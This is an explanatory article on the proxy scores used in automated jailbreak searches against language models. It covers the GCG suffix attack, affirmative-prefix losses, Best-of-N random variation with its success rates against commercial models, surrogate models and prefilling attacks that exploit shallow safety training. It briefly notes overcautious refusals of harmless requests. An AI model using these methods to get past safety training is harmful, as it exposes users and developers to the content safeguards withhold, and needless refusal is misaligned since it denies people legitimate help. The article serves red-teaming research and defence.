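# Proxy objectives in adversarial search for unsafe model outputs

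## What an adversarial search for unsafe outputs is

An adversarial search for unsafe outputs uses a program to find prompts that make a language model produce content its developer trained it to withhold. Companies and researchers run these searches to find a model's weak points before malicious users do. The program tries a prompt, scores the result, changes the prompt and tries again, often many thousands of times. The tester's *true objective* is to find prompts that make a harmful response likely. But harm is slow and expensive to judge, and nobody has a formula for it, so the program usually optimizes a quantity that is easier to measure, the *proxy objective*. A good proxy score is useful only to the extent that it corresponds to the harm the tester is looking for.

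### How a language model replies, and why it refuses

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next.

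The probability of a whole stretch of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken after the ones before it:

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid \text{prompt}, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.02 to "Sure" as its first token, 0.9 to a comma after it, and 0.5 to "here" after that. The chance that the reply opens with those three tokens is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.009, or 0.9%.

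After its first training on large amounts of text, a model will continue almost any text it is given. Developers then train it further, partly so that it refuses dangerous requests. *Against The Achilles’ Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, describes the two usual steps: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers steer the training. This training can also make models refuse harmless requests. For example, the survey describes models that refuse to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program.

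Safety training makes a model more likely to open its response with a refusal, but the model can still open by complying, and some wordings of a request may make that likely again. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. In prompt injection, a related problem, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to hijack a task that the user set.

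A red team is a group that attacks a system in its owner's interest. Lin and colleagues distinguish red teaming from hacking on this basis, describing it as a controlled exercise, typically run by the developer, whose findings are used to fix the model. The model under test is called the *target model*.

### The four parts of a search

Every search of this type needs a space of prompts, a way to propose changes, a score and a stopping test. In a harmless example, a developer has trained a model never to write limericks, and a red team wants to know whether it ever will.

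The space is the set of inputs the search may try. Some methods keep the request fixed and vary only a string of tokens after it (a suffix), while others rewrite the whole prompt. *AutoRISE* (2026) sorts existing methods by this choice and adds larger spaces: written descriptions of attack strategies, and the program code that carries out the attack. Even a 20-token suffix has about 10<sup>89</sup> possible values with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, so no search can try them all.

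The search can propose new prompts by swapping one token for another, by having a second language model rewrite the last attempt, or by using a genetic algorithm to mutate and recombine the best prompts so far. People can also write the prompts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe automated and human attacks as the same loop of four steps (propose, score, select, update). They also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people carried out this loop by hand.

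The score determines which proposals the search keeps. A yes-or-no score for whether the model wrote a limerick gives little guidance at the start, when every attempt fails and a near miss scores the same as a hopeless attempt. A graded score, such as the probability that the reply opens with "Sure, here is", can rise long before the first limerick appears. Such a compliant opening is called an *affirmative prefix*, and many attacks maximise its probability.

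Lin and colleagues' framework has three parts (a state space, a search goal and a search operation) and includes the stopping test in the goal. The test is better treated as a separate part, because a search can optimise one quantity and use another to decide when to stop. For example, it might raise the probability of the affirmative prefix at every step but stop only when a reader finds a limerick. Other searches stop when their budget runs out. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system whose first stage moves on from a request at the first success or when it has used up its budget of queries to the target model. Query budgets can be large. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a widely used attack from 2023, takes 256,000 queries to optimise one 20-token suffix, based on Nasr and colleagues' account of 500 steps with 512 queries each.

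### What the tester can see

The tester's access to the target model limits both the proposals and the score. With *white-box* access, the tester has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can compute gradients. A gradient shows how fast, and in which direction, the score would change if each number in the input changed slightly. It doesn't show which input would score highest. An image search can follow the gradient directly, because a pixel can become slightly brighter. Text can't be changed this gradually, because there are no tokens partway between one token and another. GCG therefore uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, then tests them. Nasr and colleagues still call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text itself.

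With *black-box* access, the tester can send prompts and see what the model returns. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between access that includes token probabilities and access to the finished text alone. *REPRO* (2026), a paper on a black-box attack, calls the version with probabilities "gray-box". This difference determines which proxies the tester can use. A tester who sees only text cannot directly read the probability of an affirmative prefix, and has to score the text of the reply instead.

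The usual tool for that is a *judge*, a classifier or language model that decides or scores whether a response is harmful. Judges also supply most of the field's headline numbers. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of tested requests for which a judge or a human counts the attack as successful:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} I(i)$$

Here *D* is the set of requests, and *I* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The formula does not specify how to judge success. Lin and colleagues point out that some papers look for stock refusal phrases while others ask a language model, so ASR can mean different things in different papers. Shared benchmarks have narrowed the differences. *Paper2Skill* (2026) credits HarmBench with standardising the behaviours that testers try to elicit, and JailbreakBench with standardising behaviours, system prompts, conversation templates and scoring.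 It also repeats a warning from the StrongREJECT benchmark that a model that has stopped refusing has not necessarily given useful help.

An ASR also depends on how many tries each request gets. If an attack works on 2% of independent tries, its ASR against the same model is 2% with one try per request and 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%, with a hundred.

### Where proxies came from

Searching on a stand-in is older than chatbots. It began with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to test how easily an attacker could get malicious samples past several widely used classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that changes too small to notice could make a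 network assign an image to a class the attacker chose. In one set of examples, a network classified varied photographs correctly before the changes and labelled them all as ostriches afterwards.

Szegedy and colleagues wrote down exactly what they wanted. For an image *x* and a wanted label *l*, find the smallest change *r* that makes the classifier *f* give that label:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r) = l$$

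with every pixel staying in its valid range. The trouble is the condition *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*. It is either true or false, and it is just as false for a change that almost works as for one that does nothing. So they replaced it with a loss, a number that falls smoothly as the classifier comes closer to giving the wanted label:

$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l)$$

The constant *c* sets the penalty for changing the image. They searched over values of *c* and checked the classifier's label each time. The loss guided the search, but success still depended on the original yes-or-no question of whether the classifier gave label *l*.

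The loss they used was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the wanted label, but the problem doesn't require that choice. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses for the same goal in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), each meant to be zero or below exactly when the classifier gives the wanted label. They ran each loss on 1,000 random instances, with 20 rounds of tuning for the constant and 10,000 steps of gradient descent per round. The table shows their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for one of the three methods they tried for keeping pixels in range. Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. "Hardest label" means the wrong digit that was hardest to reach from each image.

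| Loss | What it measures | Success, random label | Success, hardest label | Mean distortion, hardest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 7.76 |
| f2 | Best rival's lead over the wanted label, in probabilities | 44% | 18% | 2.93 |
| f3 | Smoothed version of f2 | 44% | 17% | 3.09 |
| f4 | Shortfall of the wanted label's probability below 0.5 | 55% | 24% | 3.55 |
| f5 | A logarithm of the wanted label's probability | 100% | 100% | 6.42 |
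| f6 | Best rival's lead over the wanted label, in logits | 100% | 100% | 6.03 |
| f7 | Smoothed version of f6 | 100% | 100% | 6.20 |

The distortion figures are averages over successful attacks only, and f2, f3 and f4 succeeded on few images, so their low figures are not evidence that they are better losses.

f2 measures the gap between labels in probabilities, and f6 measures it in logits. Both reach zero on exactly the same images, because the label with the highest logit always has the highest probability. Yet the search on f2 failed on 82% of the hardest cases, while the search on f6 failed on none. This can happen because f2 barely changes at the start of a search. For example, if an image has a logit of 20 for its true digit and 0 for the wanted one, and the search raises the second to 5, the gap in logits falls by a quarter, from 20 to 15. The gap in probabilities starts at almost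 exactly 1 and falls by less than a millionth.

Carlini and Wagner give an explanation along these lines. They measured the slope of one loss as about 2<sup>−20</sup> at the original image and 2<sup>−1</sup> at the nearest successful one, a ratio of roughly half a million. The search uses a single constant to weigh the loss against the size of the change. A constant large enough to get the search moving at the start is far too large later on, when it drives the search quickly towards the label without limiting the change to the image. In their table, cross-entropy always succeeded, though with about 29% more distortion than f6, and the failures occurred with f2, f3 and f4. Their text nevertheless names cross-entropy as the worst performer of the seven.

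Two of the losses also require more than the goal does. With ten digits to choose from, a label can win with a probability of 0.4, but f4 is still above zero at that point. Cross-entropy has a milder form of the same fault, since it keeps falling as confidence rises after the label has changed. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, attributes the advantage of f6 to the fact that it is zero once the classifier gives the wanted label. From then on, the search only has to make the change smaller.

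These differences affected what people believed about security. A defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which used the objective f6, succeeded against it every time.

*ECHO* (2026) reports a similar comparison for language models, changing only the score while keeping the search procedure, budget and target model (Llama-2-7B-Chat) fixed over 100 requests. Random scores did worst. Counting how many of the request's words appeared in the reply did better, and the average log-probability of an affirmative prefix did better still. HarmSig, the paper's own measure of how harmful the full response is, did best. The prefix score reached only about a third of HarmSig's result, even though it used token probabilities and HarmSig did not. The experiment covers only one small, old model and tests the paper's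 own method. HarmSig also learned from the harmfulness verdicts of stronger models, which gives it an advantage if similar models grade the outcome. It seems safe to conclude that the choice of score matters a great deal, but the exact ratio is much less certain.

Szegedy and colleagues could always tell whether an attack on an image classifier had worked by checking the label it gave. For language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that "harmful" has no formal definition to check against, so attackers use proxy objectives to guide the search and other language models to judge whether the outputs are harmful.

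### Proxy objective and surrogate model

A search can also use a stand-in for the target model. Suppose the red team in the limerick example has only black-box access to the target. It downloads an open model, searches for prompts that make that model likely to begin with "Sure, here is", and sends the best ones to the target. The open model is called a *surrogate model* because it replaces the target during the search. This is separate from the proxy objective, here the affirmative prefix, which replaces what the search scores. When a prompt found on one model also works on another, the attack *transfers*.

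*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes an attacker who does not know a classifier's exact decision rule but can reliably evade it by training a surrogate on similar data. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow used 800 queries each to train substitutes for commercial classifiers from Amazon and Google. Adversarial examples built with these substitutes made Amazon's classifier err 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. But transfer is not guaranteed. When Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial digits made for each of six small networks on the other five, error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%.

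Papers use the words "proxy" and "surrogate" inconsistently. *Snare* (2026), a paper on a defence, uses the name "adversarial surrogate loss" for a proxy objective that scores the probability of a chosen reply. Lin and colleagues mention an attack that uses a "proxy model" to filter its suffixes.

If the winning prompts get no limericks out of the target model, the tester can check whether the proxy or the transfer failed by reading the surrogate's replies to the same prompts. Replies that open with "Sure, here is" and continue with a sonnet suggest that the proxy is at fault. If the surrogate wrote real limericks and the target refused, the attack did not transfer.

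## Stating the true goal, and why it cannot be searched directly

Two papers write the tester's true objective as a formula. One sums the probabilities of all harmful responses, and the other averages a judge's score over the model's responses. Both formulas are exact, but evaluating either in full takes more computation than any search can perform.

### Two ways to write the goal

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, call their version the *oracle objective*:

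$$\min_{\theta} \; -\log \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_x} p(y \mid \theta)$$

Here *x* is the request the tester starts from, and θ is the attack prompt, the text the target model receives. The term *p*(*y* | θ) is the probability that the model answers θ with the exact response *y*. A judge *r*(*x*, *y*) returns 1 if *y* is a harmful answer to *x* and 0 if not, and 𝒴<sub>x</sub> is the set of responses that get a 1. The sum is therefore the total probability of a harmful response. Taking its negative logarithm gives a loss to minimise and doesn't change which prompt is best.

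The logarithm has to come after the sum. Suppose a model knows only two limericks. Prompt A makes it write the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.0001, while prompt B gives each a probability of 0.1. The tester needs only one limerick, so A is the better attack, with a total probability of about 0.5 against 0.2. But adding the logarithms of the separate probabilities would rank B higher (−4.6 against −9.9), because that sum is high only when every limerick is likely.

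Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, start from the responses that the model actually gives. In the same notation, their objective is:

$$\max_{\theta \in \Phi(x)} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid \theta)}\big[\, s(x, y) \,\big]$$

Φ(*x*) is the set of prompts the attacker may use, such as the request followed by any suffix. 𝔼 is the average over responses drawn at random from the model, and *s* is the judge's score for how harmful a response is.

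If the judge gives a correct yes or no, the two objectives are the same. Each harmful response adds its probability times 1 to the average, and every other response adds nothing, which leaves the sum in the first formula. Geisler and colleagues show that the average also has a clear meaning when the judge gives a calibrated probability, such as 0.7 for a response that is 70% likely to be harmful:

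$$\sum_{y} P(\text{harmful} \mid y)\; p(y \mid \theta) = P(\text{harmful} \mid \theta)$$

This is again the total probability of harm, now with an allowance for doubtful cases.

A judge's score has to be right for the responses that the search finds, and a judge that is well calibrated on ordinary responses can still be wrong about these. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on responses to attacks and found that many judges performed close to random guessing.

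The two objectives can also favor different prompts if the score measures severity. For example, a judge might give 0 to a refusal, 0.4 to a slightly rude limerick, and 1 to a very rude one. A prompt that always produces a slightly rude limerick averages 0.4, while one that produces a very rude limerick 30% of the time and a refusal otherwise averages 0.3. If only very rude limericks count as harmful, maximizing the average selects the first prompt, which never succeeds.

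### Too many responses and too many prompts

The sum in the oracle objective has too many terms to compute. Geisler and colleagues evaluate their attacks on responses of up to 512 tokens, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>2292</sup> different responses of that maximum length. Only a tiny share of these would be harmful, but there would still be too many to list.

The tester can avoid the list by sampling some responses, having them judged and averaging the results. If a prompt works 10% of the time, 100 samples give an estimate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. That is practical for one prompt but not for a search. GCG, the suffix attack described earlier, tries 256,000 candidates in a full run. With 100 samples each, that is 25.6 million responses, or about 13 billion tokens at 512 tokens per response. Geisler and colleagues use at most four responses per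 step, cut off at 128 tokens, and choose some of them deliberately instead of drawing them at random.

There are also too many possible prompts to test them all. A program that tested a billion 20-token suffixes per second would need about 10<sup>73</sup> years to try every one. Real searches move in small steps instead, but even these are hard to choose. Changing one token of a 20-token suffix gives about 600,000 possible new suffixes, and GCG tests 512 of them per step, less than 0.1%. If the only improvement requires changing two tokens at once, the search has to find it among about 170 billion possible pairs of changes.

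This obstacle would remain even if the true objective took no effort to compute. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that gradient attacks on undefended image classifiers generally succeed completely, whatever the model's size. Automated attacks on language models typically fall well short of that, even when the model has no special defence.

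### Harm is hard to define and slow to label

Somebody has to decide which responses belong in the set 𝒴<sub>x</sub>. Zhu and colleagues require a response to be complete, on-topic, detailed and realistic. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, count any information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete, because an attacker could use fragments. By analogy, a limerick that stops after three lines would count under the second rule but not the first.

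Developers also disagree about what their models should refuse. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A high score on such a test might show a weak defence or just a different policy.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal et al., 2026) defines harm through written policies instead of a fixed list of requests. It takes its policies from the 14 categories of Llama Guard, Meta's content classifier, and counts any response that breaks one as harmful. This covers more kinds of harm, and a tester can update a policy more easily than a long list of examples. But the definition of harm is still partly vague, because a judge has to interpret the policy for each response.

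Human judgement is too slow to guide a search. Zhu and colleagues labelled 800 responses by hand to check existing judges, but GCG tries 256,000 candidates to find one suffix. At one minute per response, labelling one response for each candidate would take about 4,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. Human judgement can also be wrong, and Rando and colleagues note that non-experts struggle to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

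### Most samples carry no signal

Suppose a prompt produces a limerick once in a million tries. The chance of seeing at least one in *n* tries is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n$$

which is 63% after a million tries and reaches 95% at about three million. Measuring the rate to within about 10% takes around 100 million tries, enough to see about 100 successes.

A search has to tell better prompts from worse ones, even if it doesn't measure their success rates precisely. If one prompt produces an unsafe output once in a million tries and another does so twice in a million, and the search samples each 1,000 times, both score zero 99.7% of the time, so the scores almost never show that the second prompt is better.

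In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. A single response shows only whether the behaviour occurred, not how likely it was. They found that many prompts that seem not to produce the behaviour have an elicitation probability that is below 0.01 but not zero. Small evaluations miss these rare behaviours, which then appear when a deployed model handles far more requests. Their method extrapolates from the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

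Importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events, draws more samples from places where the event is common, then weights the results to correct for that. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tries this for inputs that make a model output one particular token. The method has to find such inputs first, so the paper considers it at least as hard as adversarial search. As an alternative, the paper fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates the probability from that, without finding an example. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, warns that this can give biased results when the activations are not normally distributed. Neither approach helps a red team that needs an actual prompt,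 and a single token is a much simpler target than a harmful response.

### Best-of-N: searching with almost no guidance

One response to these obstacles is to keep trying without a score. Best-of-N jailbreaking, the method of Hughes and colleagues, randomly changes a request, for example by scrambling or capitalizing some letters. It sends this variant to the target model, and a judge classifies the response as harmful or not. If the response is not harmful, the method makes a new variant of the original request and tries again, up to a total of *N* tries. It uses the judge's verdict only to decide when to stop, so failed attempts don't inform later ones.

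Hughes and colleagues ran this on 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They reviewed the flagged responses by hand because the judge sometimes flagged harmless ones. The table shows their success rates on three commercial models of the time and the combined costs they calculated for the target model and the judge.

| Target model | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% ($9) | 74% ($87) | 89% ($866) |
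| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% ($14) | 63% ($135) | 78% ($1,352) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% ($34) | 30% ($343) | 50% ($3,428) |

Sending each request once, unchanged, succeeded for 0.6% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 500 tries, making random changes to the request produced a success rate on these three models 3.5 to 22 times that of resending it unchanged. The conference version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that the method also works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

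Success grows with *N*, but much more slowly than it would if all requests were equally hard. In that case, a 49% success rate on GPT-4o after 100 tries would become 99.9% after 1,000. The measured figure was 74%, because the easy requests fall early and the hard ones remain. Hughes and colleagues found that the results roughly follow a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between models. For GPT-4o, the left-hand side is 0.71 at 100 tries, 0.30 at 1,000 and 0.12 at 10,000, so each tenfold increase in tries cuts it to about 40% of its previous value. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though it tended to underestimate the rate for the models that were easiest to break.

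Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a similar law from the spread in difficulty. They assume that the success probability of a single try varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after *N* tries then falls in proportion to *N*<sup>−α</sup>, where a small α means that many requests are very hard. Using 100 tries per request, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of tries grows, so comparing them at a single number can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variants did worse than an attack called ADV-LLM with one try each,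 but had overtaken it by 15 tries.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the fixed exponent. He models the difficulty of requests as roughly log-normal, which gives fewer extremely hard requests than the beta distribution does. The exponent then rises slowly with *N*, so a forecast with a fixed exponent would be too low at very large budgets. He tested this on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to the models' internal representation of the prompt instead of changing its letters. The disagreement matters little for a forecast at ten times the measured budget, but a lot for a developer who wants to know what happens after a million tries.

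Best-of-N also departs slightly from the true objective because it finds a single harmful response, which the prompt may have produced by chance. When Hughes and colleagues resent their successful text prompts at the same randomness setting, the rate at which they worked again ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hu and colleagues reduce the role of chance by sampling five responses for each prompt and keeping only prompts for which the judge marks all five as harmful. A prompt that works half the time has a 3% chance of passing this test, and one that works 90% of the time has a 59% chance.

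Best-of-N is a useful baseline for a tester choosing a proxy. If a search guided by a proxy can't beat random variants using the same amount of compute, the proxy isn't helping.

### What a good proxy needs

A proxy has to take little enough computation to evaluate for every candidate. It also has to be graded, meaning its values must differ enough between bad attempts to guide the search from the start. The losses that failed in Carlini and Wagner's experiments did not meet this second requirement.

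The proxy objective should also be *consistent*, meaning that a better score always indicates a stronger attack. The term comes from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), which reports breaking thirteen published defences for classifiers and lists an inconsistent loss as an issue in five of them. The paper treats this as a separate problem from a loss that is hard to optimise, because with an inconsistent loss even a perfect search can end in a failed attack.

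Zhu and colleagues name two ways for a proxy to miss the goal. A *misspecified* proxy can be satisfied without achieving the true objective. An *overconstrained* one demands more than the objective needs, which makes it needlessly hard to satisfy. Both faults show up if the proxy is the probability that a reply opens with "Sure, here is":

$$P(\text{opening}) - P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{opening, no harm}) - P(\text{harm, other opening})$$

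The first term on the right is the credit the proxy gives to replies that begin with the desired opening but do nothing harmful (misspecification). The second is the credit it withholds from harmful replies that begin some other way (overconstraint). Suppose prompt A produces the opening 90% of the time and a limerick 5% of the time, always after that opening. Prompt B produces the opening 10% of the time and a limerick 60% of the time, mostly without the opening. The proxy scores A higher, although B is twelve times as likely to produce a limerick.

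It is difficult to meet all these tests at once. An average over many judged responses is consistent if the judge is accurate, but it takes a lot of compute and is zero for almost every prompt early in a search. The probability of an opening takes little compute and is graded, but it is inconsistent. Jones and colleagues faced the same choice when measuring how likely a model was to give useful instructions. They could calculate the probability of one specific answer in a single pass through the model, but that might not reflect the chance of a useful answer in general. The probability of a key word within that answer took just as little compute and gave higher values, but it corresponds to an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply. Sampling many replies and checking them for the key word came closest to what they wanted but took the most compute. They used the first two measures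 for most of their experiments.

### Have unclear objectives stalled the field?

In a 2025 position paper, Rando and colleagues argue that problems like these are holding back research on both attacks and defences. Besides the lack of a definition of harm, they point to the lack of any natural limit on attacks. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually cap how much each pixel may change, which lets them compare methods. A jailbreak can be any text. It can even be a request to repeat a harmful passage that the user supplied, which reveals no new weakness. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers often can't repeat a measurement. Schwinn and colleagues independently reached much the same conclusion.

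Vague objectives can't be the whole explanation for slow progress, because research on image classifiers had a clear goal and still did not produce robust models. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the defences they examined, even though the original evaluations had tried to use attacks tailored to each defence. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 broken defences across several such studies, and blame poor evaluation. Rando and colleagues themselves say that resistance to small changes in an image remains largely unsolved after a decade.

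The clear goal did provide a way to catch mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues could refute a defence by producing images that it mislabelled, and nobody could argue about whether the labels were wrong. With a jailbreak, the two sides can disagree about whether the response was harmful. This difference supports the narrower claim that unclear objectives make progress hard to measure. The paper's formal statement of its position is roughly this, but its title makes the stronger claim that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress".

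On the attack side, that title is hard to defend. In a comparison by Hu and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 3% of requests to Claude 3.5, Best-of-N on 78% and their own method on 96%. The methods had different budgets, but judge error is far too small to explain a 93-point gap, since Zhu and colleagues found that common judges overstated success by up to 30 points. Zhu and colleagues also raised GCG's success on Llama-3 from 16% to 70% by changing only the response opening it targeted. The old proxy had limited the attack, and fixing it did not require a formal definition of harm.

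Both position papers recommend working on smaller problems with exact goals. Schwinn and colleagues suggest, for example, training a model to reveal a key only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Researchers can then tell for certain whether a search has succeeded, and they know that a solution exists. But the search can still be hard. If a nearly correct trigger has no effect on the model, the search gets no signal until it finds the exact one, which is as hard as finding any other rare event.

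Schwinn and colleagues also raise the main objection to their own proposal, that success on simplified problems may not carry over to real ones. Their example is that rewording a harmful request in the past tense jailbroke most leading models, a weakness that people found by studying the real problem after automated searches had missed it. Rando and colleagues would keep both kinds of work but want researchers to state in each paper whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or build scientific understanding. A loose definition of harm can be good enough for the first aim, while they favour exact sub-problems for the second.

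## The probability of a chosen opening as the proxy

The idea of targeting an affirmative prefix came from manual jailbreaking, where people told models to start their replies with "Sure". *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a loss and introduced GCG to minimise it.

### The loss

Suppose the request is "Write a limerick about a cat" and the chosen opening is "Sure, here is a limerick about a cat:". If the opening *y*\* has *H* tokens, the loss for an attack prompt θ is the negative logarithm of its probability:

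$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p(y^* \mid \theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y^*_i \mid \theta, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{i-1})$$

To compute the probability of the chosen opening, the program places the opening after the prompt and runs the model once, which gives the probability of every token in the opening. This proxy takes little computation because the model doesn't have to write a reply.

Zou and colleagues considered two other targets. One was a complete harmful answer, but most requests have many possible answers, and the model may be unlikely to give the one the tester picks. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted suffixes that work on many. The other target was the first token alone. But a suffix could make "Sure" more likely with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke, which produces nothing harmful. An opening that repeats the request keeps the reply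 closer to the subject.

The loss puts no condition on the rest of the reply. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the probability of an opening is the total probability of every reply that begins with it. In the example, these include limericks, sonnets and replies that stop at the colon. Geisler and colleagues describe the loss as a special case of their objective, the judge's average score. In this case, the search considers only one reply, the affirmative one, and always assigns it the maximum score.

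### How GCG lowers the loss

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each position in the suffix. A token enters the model as a list of zeros with a single one at its own place in the vocabulary, so the gradient has an entry for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is a rough estimate of how the loss would change if that token stood at that position.
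2. At each position, shortlist the tokens whose entries predict the largest fall in the loss.
3. Draw a batch of single-token swaps at random from the shortlists.
4. Run the model on each swapped suffix to get its actual loss, and keep the suffix with the lowest.

Zou and colleagues shortlisted 256 tokens at each of 20 positions, which gives 5,120 candidate swaps per step, less than 1% of all possible swaps. GCG tests 512 of these candidates per step. The fourth operation corrects for errors in the gradient.

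An older method, AutoPrompt, is almost the same as GCG, but it picks one position at each step and tests swaps only there. Zou and colleagues compared the two by having each search for prompts that made a model output an exact string, on average 16 tokens long. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with the open model Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, while AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and 3%. The string itself was the goal in this experiment, so every failure came from the search rather than the proxy. *Claudini* (2026) also isolates the search, by comparing how well GCG and its successors force random strings of tokens within a fixed compute budget.

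When GCG optimised a separate suffix for each harmful request, it succeeded on 99% of requests with Vicuna and 56% with Llama-2, counting any compliant answer as a success. GCG can also optimise one suffix for many requests by adding up their losses. Zou and colleagues trained a suffix this way on 25 requests, and it worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama-2.

These figures depend on a lenient definition of success. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which follows their procedure, describes an automatic test that counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of about 30 strings, such as "I'm sorry" and "unethical". A reply containing only the affirmative prefix would pass.

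### Why an opening can stand for a whole reply

A model continues its own text just as it continues a user's, so a reply that begins by complying tends to go on complying. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly doesn't teach models to stop partway through such a reply, because it changes little beyond the first few tokens. They call this *shallow safety alignment*.

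The probability of a harmful reply *h* is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of beginning a limerick and, once it has begun, an 80% chance of finishing it. Training that lowers only the chance of beginning, to 0.1%, cuts the chance of a complete limerick from 40% to 0.08%. The model looks safe, but if a prompt gets it to begin a limerick, it still has an 80% chance of finishing.

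Qi and colleagues compared two safety-trained open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base versions, which had no safety training. On a set of 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained models opened with one of a few stock refusals about 96% of the time. When the researchers started the base Llama-2's reply with such a refusal, the share of harmful replies fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. So a model can appear safe just by learning to open with a refusal. The researchers also gave both versions of each model the same harmful answers. The two versions' next-token probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

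They suggest this follows from how developers train models. People who write example answers rarely write one that begins to comply and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores replies the model produces, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, training has almost no harmful continuations to penalise.

*Prefilling* means writing the start of the model's reply for it. When Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57% of the time. They then trained the model further on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. The success rate with five prefilled tokens fell to 3%, and GCG's success rate on AdvBench, the benchmark of Zou and colleagues, fell from 66% to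 19%.

This is good evidence that shallow training explains much of the affirmative-prefix proxy's success. It doesn't explain all of it, since the extra training only reduced GCG's success rate from 37% to 18% on the set of 330 requests.

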